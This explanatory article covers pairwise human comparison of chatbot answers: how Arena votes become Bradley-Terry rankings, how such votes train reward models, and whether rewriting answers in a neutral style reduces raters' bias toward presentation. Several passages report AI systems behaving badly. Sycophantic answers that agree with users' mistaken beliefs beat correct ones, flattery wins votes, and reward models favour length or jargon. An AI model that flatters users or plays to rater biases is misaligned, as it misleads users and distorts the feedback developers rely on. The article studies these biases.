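# Rewriting model answers into a neutral style before human raters compare them

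## How raters compare answers, and what counts as style

Pairwise comparison is a standard way to evaluate an AI chatbot's answers. A person, called a rater, reads two answers to the same prompt (the question or instruction given to the chatbot) and votes for the better one. Developers use the votes to rank language models, the systems that write the answers, and to train new ones. Both the way an answer is written and what it claims can sway raters. One proposed remedy is to rewrite both answers in the same plain style before raters compare them.

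### The vote

The best-known public example is Arena, a website that university researchers opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) describe how it works. A visitor types any prompt, and the site picks two models and shows their answers side by side, without names. The visitor votes for one of them, presses "tie" or "both are bad", or keeps chatting until one model does better. The names appear only after the vote. Votes on models whose names the visitor already knows do not count towards the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*. By 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) had collected 9,241,799 votes on 427 models.

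Chiang and colleagues ask raters to compare answers rather than score them out of ten because it is hard to hold so many visitors to the same grading rubric. Two people might give the same answer a seven and a nine, but both can usually tell which of two answers they prefer. Chiang and colleagues also filter out conversations that contain the name of a model or its maker, so that brand doesn't influence the votes. The filter only catches names, so raters can still recognize a model by its style, such as frequent use of headings and emoji.

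Each verdict is recorded as a preference label. *RENEW* (2026), a paper that applies the method to models of how an environment behaves, sets the label to 0 if the rater prefers the first item, 1 if the rater prefers the second, and 0.5 if the rater judges them equal. The label doesn't record whether the preferred item was more accurate or just easier to read, or how close the decision was.

Collections of labels differ a good deal in who produced them. By Chiang and colleagues' count, Arena had about 243,000 conversations from about 90,000 users in January 2024, while an early dataset from the AI company Anthropic had about 339,000 conversations from 143 people. In a group that small, a few people's taste in prose can strongly affect the labels. Some evaluations use no human raters. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) use a language model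 as the judge and turn its verdicts into scores the same way Arena does.

### From votes to a ranking

That way is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that gives each competitor a single score and turns the difference between two scores into a probability of winning:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

Here a and b are the scores of models A and B, and exp is the exponential function. If the scores are equal, the probability is one half, and it approaches 1 as a − b increases. The probability depends only on this difference, so adding the same amount to every score doesn't change it.

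*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces the formula to Ernst Zermelo, who worked it out for chess in 1928, and to Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who rediscovered it in 1952. In practice, analysts use the formula in reverse, starting with the votes people cast and finding the scores that would have made those votes most probable.

Arena first used Elo, the chess rating system, which adjusts a player's rating after every game and gives recent games more weight. That suits players who improve, but most language models don't change after release. Because the site also has every vote on record, LMSYS, the research group behind it, switched to fitting ratings to all the votes at once, regardless of order. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) announced the change and explained that a tie would count as half a win and half a loss.

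For a worked number, take two models from Arena's list of 22 November 2026. Gemini 4 Carbon stood first with 1,527 points and Claude Fable 5.2 eighth with 1,502. Published scores are on the chess scale: as Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, explain, Arena multiplies the fitted scores by 400 and adds 1,000, which makes no difference to the predictions. Chess ratings also use powers of ten where the formula above uses exp, so the gap of 25 points has to be divided by 400 and multiplied by 2.303, the natural logarithm of ten. That gives a − b = 0.144, and

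P = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.144)) = 0.536

Excluding ties, the top model should win about 54 of every 100 votes against the model in eighth place. Because this margin is so small, a slight but consistent influence on raters' votes can move a model several places on the leaderboard.

Because each model has a single score, the formula fixes the odds between any two models, even if nobody has compared them. If A beats B at odds of 2 to 1, and B beats C at 3 to 1, the odds of A beating C must be 6 to 1. Hamilton and colleagues show that the whole formula can be derived from this multiplication rule. The rule lets Arena rank hundreds of models when most pairs have rarely or never been compared. It also means that when a model wins votes in one pairing, for good reasons or bad, its predicted results against all the others improve.

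### Training on votes

Preference labels are used to rank models on leaderboards and also for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a language model towards answers that people prefer. Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, so developers use preference data as a proxy, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

*Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) describes the usual sequence. A pretrained language model writes several candidate answers to each prompt, and raters compare them in pairs. The developers then use the resulting labels to train a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a numerical score. For each labelled pair, the training procedure uses the Bradley-Terry formula to convert the difference between the two scores into a probability,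 then adjusts the reward model to make the rater's choice more probable. After many thousands of pairs, the reward model can score answers that no rater has seen. In the last step, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

Arena and reward models use the same equation, but *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) points out that Arena gives one score to a model across all its prompts, whereas a reward model gives a score to one answer, given its prompt. Some newer methods drop the separate reward model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey with the same title as Lambert's book, covers one such method, direct preference optimization, which trains the language model on the labels in a single stage and depends on them just as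 much.

Whichever method a developer uses, many qualities end up combined in one number. Slides for the RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* list helpfulness and honesty among the qualities a reward model has to compress this way. The number also reflects how pleasant an answer is to look at, whether or not anyone intended it to.

### Presentation and content

Style, or presentation, covers length, formatting, tone, register and word choice, as far as these can change without changing the claims. Content covers the claims, the reasoning, the steps and the stated degree of certainty.

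Style and substance are sometimes easy to tell apart. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* imagines a model A that writes good code and gets its facts right in terse replies, and a model B that is weaker on substance but writes long, flowery answers with attractive formatting. A is clearly better on substance and B on style. The two are harder to separate in ordinary answers, as even a very small example shows.

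Suppose someone asks how long a 5 kg frozen turkey takes to thaw in the fridge. One answer is "60 hours." The other is: "**Great question!** Usually about 60 hours, though a very cold fridge will need longer. Allow 12 hours per kilogram: 5 × 12 = 60. Don't thaw it on the counter, because the outside gets warm enough for bacteria to grow while the middle is still frozen."

Both answers give the same figure, but the second uses far more words. At least the "Great question!" and the bold type are style, because the cook would learn just as much without them.

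"Usually" is harder to classify. The hedge comes with a reason, since a cook whose fridge runs very cold should take the turkey out of the freezer earlier. Deleting it would make the answer's claim stronger than the one its writer made, so the stated degree of certainty is part of the content, even though it is often a single adverb that looks like a matter of tone. Chatbots use such words so often that a rater may well read this one as a verbal tic.

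The multiplication lets someone with a 7 kg bird work out that the answer is 84 hours, and lets someone who doubts the figure check it. But it also adds length without changing the conclusion, so it too could be mistaken for padding. LMSYS describes the same difficulty on a larger scale. When a model writes out its reasoning on a hard question, the answer may become both longer and better, in which case a vote for it is not evidence that the rater favors length itself.

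Nobody asked for the warning. An experienced cook will skip it and may resent it a little, but for someone who was about to leave the turkey on the kitchen counter overnight, it is the most useful sentence in either answer.

A rough test for cases like these is whether a reader who trusted both versions would end up believing or doing anything different. Replacing "usually" with "in most cases" changes only the presentation, but deleting "usually" changes the claim. Layout can carry meaning as well. A numbered list shows the order in which to do things, and indentation can change what a Python program does. The test doesn't settle every case, because the result depends on who is reading. A warning makes the same claim at the top of an answer as it does at the end of the sixth paragraph, but a hurried reader may miss it in the later position.

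### When votes follow presentation

The Bradley-Terry formula uses people's votes but not their reasons for voting. Suppose, as an invented example, that two models give answers equally good in content, but raters choose the one with the longer answers 60 times in 100. The fitted scores will differ by 0.405, or about 70 points on Arena's scale, which is twice the distance between first and fifteenth place on the list of November 2026. More votes would tend to average out raters' random carelessness, but would only measure their shared taste for length more precisely. A reward model trained on the same votes will give longer answers higher scores, and the language model trained against it will then write longer answers. Evidence is needed to show how strongly real raters lean towards style and, which is harder to establish, how much of that leaning is a mistake, since a longer answer about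 the turkey may deserve to win.

Neutral rewriting is meant to remove differences in style before raters vote. A rewriter, usually a language model, converts all the candidate answers to the same register, length and format, and raters compare the converted versions.

Supporters of rewriting argue that raters who no longer see differences in polish will have to focus on what the answers claim. Others want raters to judge the answers as written, because they consider presentation part of what a user receives and think a rewriter that trims a hedge or smooths over a confused step changes the answer being tested. A third group shares the worry about style but would leave the answers alone and adjust for style when analyzing the votes. In this method, called style control, analysts add features such as length and the number of headings to the Bradley-Terry model to estimate what the ranking would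 be if styles were equal.

Much of this disagreement is about facts that experiments can test. They can measure how much style a rewriter actually removes, since habits of wording, or the order in which a model makes its points, may survive a change of format. They can also check which claims, steps and hedges the rewriter drops, and whether it adds anything new. Finally, they can test whether raters judge correctness better after rewriting. Preference labels alone are not enough to establish this. Votes may shift because raters are no longer swayed by polish or because they have lost a useful clue, and distinguishing the two requires ground truth, an independent record of which answer is correct.

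## How neutral rewriting is carried out

One of the fullest published accounts of neutral rewriting comes from an experiment on research ideas rather than chatbot answers. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) tested whether a language model could propose projects as good as those of researchers in natural language processing. Reviewers judged the projects from written proposals, and people and models write differently. A researcher may include extra examples and implementation details that signal competence, or write in a more informal and engaging tone. Reviewers who noticed such habits could have ended up rating the author instead of the idea.

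### The experiment

Si and colleagues paid 49 experts $300 each to write one proposal within ten days. Each expert picked one of seven topics, such as coding, factuality or mathematics. The researchers matched every human proposal with AI ideas on the same topic so that neither side could gain from more exciting subjects. They compared three sets of 49 ideas: the human ideas, the AI ideas that the system ranked highest, and AI ideas that Si picked by hand from the system's output. Seventeen ideas appeared in both AI sets.

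Seventy-nine experts wrote 298 reviews, with two to four reviewers for each idea. They scored each idea from 1 to 10 for novelty, excitement, feasibility, expected effectiveness and overall quality instead of choosing between pairs. The texts would have been prepared in much the same way for a pairwise vote.

That preparation began before the writing, when the experts and the AI system received the same template. It asked for a title, a problem statement, a motivation, a proposed method, a step-by-step experiment plan, test cases and a fallback plan. They also received the same example proposal, which the researchers had summarized from an existing paper. The template probably made the proposals much more alike. For example, everyone had to give at least two concrete test cases, so no proposal could stand out just by having some. People who evaluate chatbots can seldom impose a template,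 because users ask whatever they like and expect an answer in a form that suits the question.

A language model then rewrote all the proposals in the same style.

### What the rewriter could change

Each prompt contained the template and one proposal, which was described as a student's idea even if the AI system had written it. The rewriter could change punctuation, capitalization, line breaks and bullet points, and could replace informal phrases with vocabulary closer to the template's. Much of the prompt is about layout. The rewriter had to number the sections, indent with tabs and condense the fallback plan into one paragraph. In the section on the proposed method, however, it had to keep paragraphs as paragraphs and bullet points as bullet points, presumably because breaking up an explanation can change how its steps connect.

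The rewriter could make minor changes to the phrasing but had to preserve the exact meaning. It could not add, remove or change details, drop a section, or rename a model, dataset or method. It also had to keep every clarification and example in brackets. These rules are so specific that they seem to be based on mistakes the rewriter made in earlier trials.

Two instructions changed more than the wording. The rewriter had to delete citations that were only numbers and smooth the remaining text, but it kept those that named an author. Such numbers are of little use to a reviewer without a bibliography, but once they are deleted, the reader can't tell that the claims had sources. The rewriter also had to change any version of Claude to Claude 3.5 and any version of LLaMA, Meta's family of language models, to LLaMA 3.

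This last instruction changes content. A likely reason is that a language model tends to name the older models in its training data, which could reveal that an AI wrote the proposal and make a sound plan look out of date. But updating the model names could also ruin a proposal, for example by turning a plan to compare Claude 2 with Claude 3 into a plan to compare Claude 3.5 with itself.

### The two checks

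Si and colleagues first tested whether the rewriting hid whether a human or an AI had written each idea. In a small study, expert judges distinguished AI ideas from human ones correctly 50% of the time, the rate expected from guessing. A small study gives only a rough estimate, however. With 40 judgments, for example, the margin of error would be about 15 percentage points either way. Even a precise 50% would not prove that the rewriting had removed the AI style, since *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) found that experienced users could recognize AI text after attempts to disguise it.

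Withholding the author's name often doesn't hide the source. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reviewers a total of 192 documents, a mix of AI proposals and published papers, without telling them which was which. The reviewers labelled the document AI-generated in 86% of their reviews of AI proposals and 39% of their reviews of human papers.

Si also checked every human proposal, about 44,000 words in total at an average of 902 each, to make sure that the rewrite had kept all the original content. This protected the human proposals from unfair damage, but mistakes in rewriting the AI proposals would have mattered just as much, and a rewriter could as easily improve a vague AI idea as spoil a good one. Reviewers still complained that AI ideas were unclear about implementation, so the rewriting did not remove all the vagueness.

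With these precautions in place, reviewers rated the AI ideas as more novel than the human ones, with average scores of 5.64 and 4.84. However, Zhong and colleagues note that the AI ideas' early advantage narrowed once researchers carried out the ideas.

### Choosing a rewriter and a format

An evaluator who copies this procedure must first choose a model to do the rewriting. *Voice Under Revision* (2026), a study of how language models revise personal narratives, found that revised texts could still be traced to their sources 14.3% of the time for GPT-5.4 and at close to chance for Claude and Gemini. Two evaluators who pick different models could therefore remove quite different amounts of style. The study also found that asking a model to preserve the writer's voice prevented additions better than removals. Contractions and first-person wording still tended to disappear. If the same is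 true of claims and hedges, the ban on dropping details may be the hardest part of Si and colleagues' prompt to enforce.

It also seems unwise to let one of the competing models do the rewriting. Its own answers may already be close to the style it produces, so it may barely change them while heavily rewriting its rival's. Any rewriting errors would then mostly affect the rival's answers. A model from outside the comparison avoids this problem, though it still has tendencies of its own.

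The rewriter can work on one answer at a time, as in Si and colleagues' prompt, or on both together. Seeing both lets it match their length and layout more closely, but it may also copy content from one answer into the other, such as a missing step. Rewriting answers separately prevents this and requires fewer rewrites when many models answer the same prompt. For example, ten models produce ten answers, which form 45 possible pairs. Rewriting each answer once takes 10 rewrites, which can be reused across pairs, whereas rewriting each pair together takes 90.

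A fixed template suits research proposals because they all need roughly the same parts. A template for factual questions might include an answer, a reason and any caveats. The same template would not suit a poem or a letter of condolence, where the wording is most of what the user asked for. Plain paragraphs fit more kinds of prompt, but the rewriter has to make more decisions about what belongs where.

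Length is the hardest feature to equalize. A rewriter has to choose which details to cut from the longer answer, or else pad the shorter one or make something up. Si and colleagues set no target length. The AI ideas in both sets averaged well over 1,100 words, nearly 300 more than the human ones, and a rewriter that can't add or drop details is unlikely to close that gap. An evaluator could instead give the competing models a word limit from the start. Each model would then select what to leave out, but raters would no longer see the answer that an ordinary user gets.

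### Cleaning up, auditing and paying for it

Rewriters leave their own traces in the text. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) tested AI-text detectors on 91,953 rewritten scientific abstracts. Some opened with "Here is a rewritten version:" or ended with a word count. Before running their own detectors, the researchers applied the same fixed rules to the human and AI texts, removing leftover web code and converting special characters to plain ones. The rules changed 46% of the AI rewrites and 17% of the human abstracts. A rater could have used these differences in typography to guess the source.

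*Reducing Authorship Attribution Risk in Student Texts Through Style-Conditioned Rewriting* (2026) describes a study in which 24 students chose which of two rewrites sounded more like the original writer. Some rewriting methods often left a placeholder where the writer's name should go, which could have influenced the students' choices. The researchers therefore also reported results for the pairs without placeholders, and their own method still did better. Evaluators who find a similar flaw after collecting votes can also report results without the affected pairs.

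Someone also has to check that the rewrites preserve the original meaning, since *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that models can change it substantially when asked to edit an essay. Ideally, the auditor compares each rewrite with the original text without knowing which side wrote it. Si, however, knew which proposals were human. Checking a sample reduces the work for a large collection, but it catches only common errors. The human validation of the rewritten abstracts covered 80 texts, fewer than one in a thousand.

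In expert studies, rewriting adds almost nothing to the money and time spent on reviews. Si and colleagues paid $25 for each review, and reviewers spent an average of 32 minutes on each, or about 157 hours altogether. Rewriting a thousand-word proposal takes only one more pass through a language model. On a public site like Arena, however, rewriting both answers for each of its 9.2 million votes would produce more than 18 million rewrites, far too many for people to audit.

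Live rewriting also makes users wait. Chatbots normally display an answer as they generate it, but a rewriter that needs the whole text can't start until the answer is complete. *compar:IA* (2026), a paper on the French government's public chatbot arena, cautions that slow responses may put users off regardless of content. If one rewritten answer appeared before the other, the difference in speed could also bias users' choices, so a site would need to show both at the same time. Studies that prepare their texts in advance avoid the problem.

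### Standardizing without rewording

A lighter method sorts each text into common fields without rewriting its sentences. *SGHA* (Gharat and Komiyama, 2026) used this method to compare its system for finding open research problems with other idea generators. The outputs ranged from full proposals with evaluation plans to short hypotheses. Gharat and Komiyama put each one into a "candidate packet" with fields such as title, problem statement, motivation, assumptions and risks, and marked a field "not provided" if the system had produced nothing for it. The judges were five language models, so the study doesn't show how human raters respond to this format.

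Packets are easy to audit because every sentence should also appear in the original. But they leave each writer's wording intact, and the pattern of empty fields can reveal the source. Empty fields also lowered scores in this study. A candidate with no formal problem statement could score at most 6 out of 10 for how readily the problem could be formalized. SGHA supplied a formal statement and a list of ambiguities every time, and its competitors never did. SGHA scored 7.61 for handling ambiguity, while AI-Scientist-v2, an idea generator running on Claude Opus, scored 3.57 but did better on clarity. Overall, SGHA led by only 5.99 to 5.84, and the choice of fields could explain a margin that small.

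Evaluators can also standardize the size of what they compare. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) asked 45 scientists to rate 2,960 criticisms taken from human and AI peer reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and related journals. The researchers split the human reviews by hand into single criticisms, following the reviewers' own bullet points, numbering and paragraph breaks. This prevented a review's overall length from impressing raters. But the format still differed, because each AI criticism set out a claim and then listed quotations as evidence, while the human ones kept their original prose. One thing the scientists rated was whether the evidence was sufficient, and the AI layout may have made evidence easier to find. It is unclear whether this is an unfair advantage or a better way to write a review.

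In *Ideation Arena*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) standardized the inputs by giving every competing system the titles and abstracts of the same papers and switching off outside searches. In more than 6,000 pairwise comparisons, 105 computer scientists then judged the resulting proposals, with the systems' names hidden and the left-right order random. This is a fair way to test what each system can do with the same material, but it doesn't make the proposals read alike.

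### One pair before and after

Suppose someone asks what they will pay for a £50 coat if a shop takes 20% off and then another 10% off the reduced price. The correct answer is £36. Answer A is short, plain and right, while answer B is long, heavily formatted and wrong. The rewriter must put each answer into about 20 words of plain prose.

| | As written | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Answer A | £36. 20% off £50 is £40, then 10% off that. | The price is £36. The first discount brings £50 down to £40, and the second takes 10% off £40. |
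| Answer B | **Nice find! Here's the full breakdown.** **Step 1: Combine the discounts.** 20% + 10% = 30% off. **Step 2: Work out the saving.** 30% of £50 is £15. **Final price: £35!** Tip: check the returns policy before you buy, because some shops won't take back sale items. | The price is £35. The two discounts add up to 30%, which takes £15 off the original £50 price. |

Before rewriting, B is more than four times as long as A and looks more thorough, so a hurried rater might vote for it without checking the arithmetic. After rewriting, the answers are the same length, and it is easier to see where they disagree. A rater who doesn't know how successive discounts work could still choose B.

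The rewrite of B omits the tip about returns, although it was sensible advice. Si and colleagues' prompt would have required the rewriter to keep it, which would have left B longer than A. If answer A had been just "£36", the rewriter would have had to leave it conspicuously short or add reasoning that the model never gave. Worse, a capable rewriter might correct the mistake in B without flagging it. The rater would then see two correct answers and call a tie, giving B's model half a win it hadn't earned.

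### Where the label goes

If the rater votes for A after reading the rewritten pair, a leaderboard counts the vote for the model that wrote A. A developer training a reward model has to decide whether to use the vote as a label for the rewritten texts, which the rater read, or for the originals, which the models wrote.

If the label is attached to the rewritten texts, the reward model trains on two plain answers of equal length that differ in their arithmetic. It can't learn to favor headings or length from such pairs. But it also never trains on a heading or a long answer, so the labels don't determine how it will score one later. A developer could run every new answer through the rewriter before scoring it. That would take a lot of compute, because reinforcement learning involves scoring many answers, and the language model would get no guidance on presentation.

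When the raters' choices are attached to the original answers, the reward model trains on the kind of text it will have to score in use. Some pairs will show a ten-word answer beating a long, formatted one, and over many pairs the model may learn that formatting alone doesn't make raters prefer an answer. It can still learn a bias towards length that the raters don't have, if longer answers tend to be correct more often. Suppose the longer answer is correct in 70 of 100 pairs and raters, reading the rewritten versions, always pick the correct one. A reward model that can't check the facts will do best by giving the longer answer a 70% chance of winning.

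Applying the labels to the original answers also means labeling material that no rater saw. In the coat example, the reward model would be trained on an answer marked as the loser, even though the rater never saw its useful tip about returns.

A developer could try both placements with the same votes and compare the average length of the resulting language models' answers and how much formatting they contain. *BA-DPO* (2026) uses these two measures to test a way to keep raters' shared biases out of preference training. It adjusts the formatting measure for length so that a model can't appear less biased just by writing shorter answers. The developer would also need questions with known answers to check that a model that writes more plainly hadn't become less accurate.

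## The case for rewriting answers before raters see them

Neutral rewriting takes work and can damage the answers, so its supporters need to show that raters can't set presentation aside on their own. In its strongest form, their argument has four premises:

1. When two answers have the same content, their presentation still affects which one raters choose.
2. The purpose of the comparison is to find out which answer has the better content.
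3. Telling raters to concentrate on content, or asking them to score it separately, doesn't reliably stop presentation from affecting their votes.
4. A rewriter can remove most of the difference in presentation and leave the content intact.

If all four premises are true, votes on rewritten answers should follow content more closely than votes on the originals. The premise about purpose is a choice, and a developer who wants to know which answer people most enjoy reading can reject it. The other three are empirical. Rewriters differ in what they can remove and what they damage. The claims about raters depend on how people react to style, which several experiments have measured.

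### Removing the difference or warning the rater

The Bradley-Terry formula shows why supporters prefer rewriting to a warning. Suppose that the gap between two answers' scores, a − b, has one part for content and one for presentation:

a − b = (c_A − c_B) + w × (s_A − s_B)

Here c is the quality of an answer's content, s is the amount of some style feature, such as formatting, and w is the weight the rater gives that feature.

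Telling raters to ignore formatting is meant to reduce the weight they give it to zero. The evaluator can't observe that weight directly, and it probably varies between raters and questions, so it is hard to tell whether the instruction worked. Suppose two answers are equally good in content, but the formatted one wins 60 votes in 100. An instruction that halved the weight of formatting would still leave that answer with 55. An instruction can also overcorrect, if raters warned about attractive formatting start to mark it down.

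Rewriting makes s_A equal to s_B, so the second term is zero whatever the value of w, and the evaluator doesn't need to know how biased the raters are. Orchestras audition musicians behind a screen and journals hide authors' names from reviewers for the same reason. Style control instead leaves the difference in style in place and estimates an average w from the votes.

Supporters also object that the formula for correcting votes afterwards treats content and presentation as separate, when presentation may affect how carefully a rater reads. In the example of the discounted coat, a rater impressed by the bold headings and numbered steps might never check the arithmetic. An analyst can later adjust that vote for formatting, but can't recover a check that the rater didn't make. Rewriting comes before the vote, so it at least gives the rater another chance to notice the mistake.

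### How strongly presentation sways people

In *Style Over Substance* (2025), Minghao Wu and Alham Fikri Aji had crowd workers, experts and language models compare machine-generated answers with deliberate defects. Answers with factual errors received better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical errors.

Some raters may have missed the factual errors, because spotting a false date takes knowledge or a search, while any fluent reader can spot a grammatical mistake. Their ratings therefore don't necessarily mean that they care more about grammar than about truth. Rewriting would correct the grammar and remove one bad reason for choosing the false answer, but it wouldn't help raters recognize that the answer is false. The low ratings for short answers are also ambiguous, because a very short answer may leave out something the user needs.

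Good writing can also lead raters to prefer a wrong answer. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2024) found that people sometimes preferred a convincingly written answer that agreed with the user over a correct one. A rewriter could make such an answer less convincing, but it would have to keep the agreement, which is part of the content.

A more direct test keeps the content as constant as possible and changes one feature at a time. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used this approach for five features: length, structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, GPT-4o answered 100 questions and then rewrote its answers to exaggerate the feature. In the jargon set, for example, healthy blood pressure became "hemodynamic homeostasis". GPT-4o then rewrote the exaggerated version to remove the feature. Raters compared the two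 rewrites, so both texts had whatever traces GPT-4o's rewriting leaves.

Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided the result. Paid participants in the United States and Britain judged the pairs for four of the features. The researchers judged the pairs for vagueness themselves, because those questions were about research on language processing. They also ran four reward models on the pairs.

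| Feature added to the answer | How often the human majority chose it | How often reward models chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Structure, such as lists | 89.5% | 89.5% |
| Sycophancy | about 50% | a little less often than people |
| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% |
| Vagueness | about a fifth or less | about 61% |

The human figure for vagueness is an estimate from the paper's averages. The human percentages are based on about 100 pairs per feature, so they have margins of error of up to 10 points either way.

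People strongly preferred structure, but usually rejected extra length, jargon and vagueness. Across the five features, the average correlation between having more of a feature and winning was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model. To reduce the reward models' biases, Bharadwaj and colleagues trained them further on pairs in which the answer with an exaggerated feature always lost. After this training, the models disagreed with the human majority 32.5% of the time on average, down from 39.4%.

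The figure for structure is this experiment's best evidence for rewriting, but it probably overstates how much formatting sways an ordinary rater. Participants were asked to pay close attention to both content and formatting, so they may have given layout more weight than usual. The paper's appendix also has a prompt for removing flattery where the prompt for removing structure should be. This may only be a copying mistake, but it leaves some doubt about how GPT-4o produced the plain versions.

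Majority voting exaggerates the preference as well. If 60% of people prefer one answer, a majority of three raters will choose it about 65% of the time. The agreement rates that Bharadwaj and colleagues report suggest that a single rater chose the structured version roughly three times in four, and the longer version a little over four times in ten. These figures are more relevant to a public leaderboard, because each vote on Arena comes from one person.

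The preference for structure was even smaller in ordinary preference data. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 labelled pairs from a collection that developers use to train reward models. When only one answer in a pair was structured, human raters had chosen it 65.5% of the time. The answers in a pair also differed in content, so raters may have chosen some of the structured ones because they were better.

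Jargon shows how misleading such data can be. In training pairs where only one answer contained jargon, that answer won 54.4% of the time. But when GPT-4o added jargon to an otherwise similar answer, people preferred the version without it in about four pairs out of five. Answers with jargon probably won more often in the training data because knowledgeable answers often contain technical terms, and raters valued the knowledge. The same may be true of length. However, the experiment did not perfectly separate style from content. In the paper's example about the benefits of exercise, the longer answer also mentions jogging, cycling and a daily duration, which the shorter one omits.

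*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) found a much weaker human preference for formatting. Soumik and a volunteer each read 30 pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and the other in markdown, the simple code that chatbots use for headings, bullet points and bold type. They preferred markdown 57% of the time on average, with a margin of error of about 13 points. They chose the same answer in only 53% of the pairs, little more than the 50% expected by chance.

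Two raters, one of whom ran the study, are too few to establish that people don't care about markdown. The margin of error runs from a slight preference for prose to a clear preference for markdown. But four of the five language models that judged the same 30 pairs chose markdown much more often than the raters did: Gemini 2.5 Pro 97% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 90%, Claude Sonnet 4 83% and Llama 3.3 73%. Only GPT-4o, at 53%, was close to the human rate. All five models are now old, and newer judges may behave differently.

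### Whether instructions are enough

None of these experiments compared rewriting with a plain instruction to ignore presentation, so the evidence against instructions is indirect. Some of it comes from attempts to make raters consider content separately. Wu and Aji proposed having raters score several dimensions of an answer, including factual accuracy, instead of giving a single verdict. This significantly improved language models' evaluations, especially on accuracy, but did not significantly improve those of crowd workers.

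One possible reason is that people form an overall impression and then give every quality a rating that matches it. *The State of HUMAINE* (2026) gives some support to this idea. It describes a large study by Prolific, a company that recruits people for studies and sells the resulting data. Participants talk to two unnamed models and compare them on task performance, communication style, fluidity of interaction, and trust and ethics. They also choose an overall winner. A single underlying factor accounted for 65% of the variation in these five ratings. Raters did sometimes separate the qualities, since in about 17% of votes at least one of the four ratings went against the overall choice.

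There is good evidence that asking raters to look for particular mistakes doesn't fully remove the influence of tone either. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2024), raters had to mark specific types of error, and an assertive tone still made answers seem more factual to them. It is less clear that rewriting the answers would remove this influence, because a rewriter can delete "obviously" but can't turn "is" into "may be" without changing the claim.

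Soumik tried several ways of making model judges more careful. Asking them to reason step by step reduced markdown's lead over prose from 76 percentage points to 60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 68 to 49 for Claude Sonnet 4. When Soumik added a scoring rubric and showed each pair in both orders, the lead rose again to 74 points for Gemini and 73 for Claude, above Claude's original 68. These prompts told the judges to assess qualities such as accuracy and clarity, but did not tell them to disregard formatting. Soumik recommends that evaluators either standardize the format or explicitly tell judges to disregard it, so the study gives little reason to think a direct warning would fail.

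The case that presentation affects raters is therefore stronger than the case that instructions can't correct for it. An evaluator could test whether instructions are enough by showing one group of raters the original answers with a warning about style, and another group the rewritten answers without one. If both groups did equally well on questions with known answers, the warning would be the better choice, because it takes less work and can't introduce errors into the text.

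### If people are less biased than model judges

These results may make rewriting seem unnecessary. People rejected padding, jargon and vagueness in most of Bharadwaj and colleagues' pairs, and Soumik's two raters only slightly favored markdown. Language models had the most extreme preferences. Feuer and colleagues' *Style Outweighs Substance* also found that model judges prioritized style over factuality and safety. That may justify standardizing answers for model judges, but it doesn't show that human raters need standardized answers too.

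Prolific has much more data on people, with 50,769 votes that had a clear winner, covering 51 models up to June 2026. Its analysts had a language model score the conversations for features such as how well an answer achieved the user's goal and how flattering it was. They then estimated how much each feature affected the vote, allowing for the overall strength of the two models. In an otherwise even contest, an answer with a typical advantage (one standard deviation) in achieving the goal would win about 56% of the time. With the same advantage in flattery it would win 53% of the time, and with the same advantage in length, 49%.

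These estimates depend on how the scoring model rates effectiveness and flattery, but they agree with Bharadwaj and colleagues' finding that people don't reward length for its own sake. Prolific also found that the more effective answer won without help from length or flattery about 2.5 times as often as a less effective answer won while being longer or more flattering.

Supporters of rewriting can point out that reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, scored highly for helpfulness, completeness and trustworthiness in the same data, yet finished in the bottom half of the preference ranking. Prolific describes their answers as careful and clinical, and says people were drawn to livelier ones. If their tone explains the low ranking, rewriting both answers in the same tone would help these models. It would help them less if the other answers seemed livelier partly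 because they took a closer interest in the user's situation, since that is a matter of content as well as tone.

Because the evidence is mixed, supporters have to make the case separately for each feature. The case is strongest for formatting, where people showed the largest preferences in the controlled pairs. Formatting is also relatively easy to remove. A simple program can delete bold type and headings without changing the sentences, so it can't drop a hedge or correct an arithmetic error. Lists need more care, because the layout may show the order of the steps.

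The case for rewriting is weakest for length and jargon. If raters already dislike padding, a rewriter that trims it saves the padded answer from a penalty. A model that surrounds every good answer with three paragraphs of filler might lose most comparisons as written but tie with its competitor after rewriting. That result suits someone who wants to compare only the claims, but a developer who trains on those votes will get no signal that people dislike the filler.

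People slightly prefer flattery and confidence, and this preference doesn't seem to depend on whether the answer was any good. In Prolific's data, flattery had almost no correlation with achieving the user's goal, and answers with better-judged confidence were slightly less likely to win. Both features are also hard for a rewriter to equalize. It can cut an opening compliment, but if one answer confirms a user's mistaken belief and the other corrects it, raters should still see that difference.

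Even a small preference can matter when two models are otherwise close. A model that kept a typical advantage in flattery over its rivals would gain about 20 points on Arena's scale, and only 25 points separated first place from eighth in November 2026. Prolific estimates that the share of contests decided by surface features has risen from 6.6% towards 9%, and attributes the increase to models becoming more alike in substance. The effect on a whole leaderboard may still be modest. When Prolific recalculated its ranking without the advantages from flattery, length and unfounded confidence, the new order correlated with the old one at 0.99, but Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from fifth to tenth.

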